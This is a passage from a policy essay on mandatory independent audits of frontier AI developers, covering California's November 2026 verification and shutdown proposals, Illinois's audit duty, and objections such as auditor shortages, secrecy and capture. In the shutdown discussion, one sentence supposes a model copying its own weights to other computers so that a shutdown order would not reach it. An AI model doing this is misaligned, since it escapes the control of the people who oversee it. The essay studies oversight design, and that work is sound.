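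Developers can easily ignore the threat of even a large fine if no one can show that managers received a warning before they made a reassuring statement. An auditor's report or a whistleblower's message can show this. The test logs also have to be kept long enough to serve as evidence.

Penalties can also lead companies to take more care over how they describe their models than over the models themselves. A lawyer may replace "the model cannot break into a network" with "we saw no evidence that it can", which is more accurate but less informative if the company barely looked. Requiring companies to publish how many attempts they made and which elicitation methods they used would make this rewording less useful. Similar rules should cover auditors, since a false certificate can mislead more people than a company's own claim. Illinois's requirement for the lead auditor's signature helps by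 identifying who is responsible.

### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom's executive order of 18 September told state agencies to implement SB 813 and AB 1405 sooner and to seek experts' advice on stronger laws. One idea was to place a verification organisation permanently inside each frontier laboratory, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The results appeared on 18 November in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The four experts who advised on it were Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman.

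All the recommendations are proposals. The legislature would have to pass new laws to carry most of them out, and its members return to Sacramento on 7 December. CalMatters and Random Lengths News describe the main ones:

- The state would set minimum safety and security standards, and independent verifiers would test models throughout training, development and use.
- It would license the verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill.
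- It would consider assigning verifiers to developers, so that companies no longer hired their own.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the duty would cover more kinds of incident.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would have to show that they could shut down a model, and officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous one.

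The report also proposes limits on using AI to design new AI, and disclosure of how much computing power companies use for this.

State-set standards would change the law most, because a developer could no longer raise its own threshold after a bad result. The state would have to choose a defensible threshold, but nobody yet has a reliable way to connect such thresholds to actual harm.

The proposal to assign verifiers resembles the first change in Gujarat, but published accounts of it do not mention the other two, payment from a common pool and random re-checks. If developers still paid their assigned verifiers directly, they could dispute the fee or offer the verifiers other work. The panel also suggests a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This would discourage thoroughness by making longer audits slightly more expensive for the developer, which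 a levy on revenue would not do.

The power to order a shutdown is easier to justify than to use. Officials may have only hours to decide, and they would depend on the company to explain what its agents were doing. A mistaken order could interrupt services that hospitals or businesses rely on. A shutdown order would also not affect weights that a thief or the model itself had already copied to other computers. Regular shutdown drills, observed by an outside verifier, would at least show beforehand whether the shutdown procedure worked.

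The prospects in Sacramento are fairly good. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward, but that does not mean it supports every recommendation.

### Objections to compulsory audits

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405, and said it lacked common standards and the resources for complex audits. Even the best-known team is small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping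 up with its documents.

The number of companies to audit is also small. Teams of 20 at each of the five American developers would require 100 people, about as many technical staff as the UK institute employs. A legal duty would give universities and firms a reason to train auditors, because they could count on the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in subjects such as biology or computer security. The shortage of auditors is a good reason to begin with narrow audits that state what they leave out, but not to delay the legal duty until the profession grows, because auditors will have few customers until the law requires audits.

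Secrecy is a harder problem, because an evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor, and some evidence about weapons is classified. Anthropic therefore separates the METR team from METR's other staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material. Companies planning a merger similarly let a few people examine confidential records and keep them out of commercial decisions. If a developer still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

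These arrangements protect trade secrets, but they do not give a private auditor a security clearance. The simplest solution is for government specialists to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon, and for private auditors to check whether the company followed its procedures and monitored its agents. The two groups would need to share their conclusions, or each might assume that the other had covered a problem.

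An audit that takes months could also delay every release, or finish after the company has replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine management once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. Illinois's yearly audit need not delay any release. A serious check before release would take some time, but evaluators who had followed the training would not have to start from nothing when the developer wanted to launch.

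Auditors may come to serve the developers they audit. The two can become close. OpenAI, for example, reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before hiring it as an evaluator, and Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want auditors inspected by a public-interest body modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

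Industry could also influence such a body. In the July version of SB 813, two of the commission's seven members would represent businesses that develop or use AI. Their knowledge would be useful, but they would help decide what counts as a good audit of companies like their own. Random re-checks would make bias harder to hide, because a second team would try to reproduce the auditor's results. The published descriptions of Illinois's audit duty and California's proposals do not mention such re-checks.
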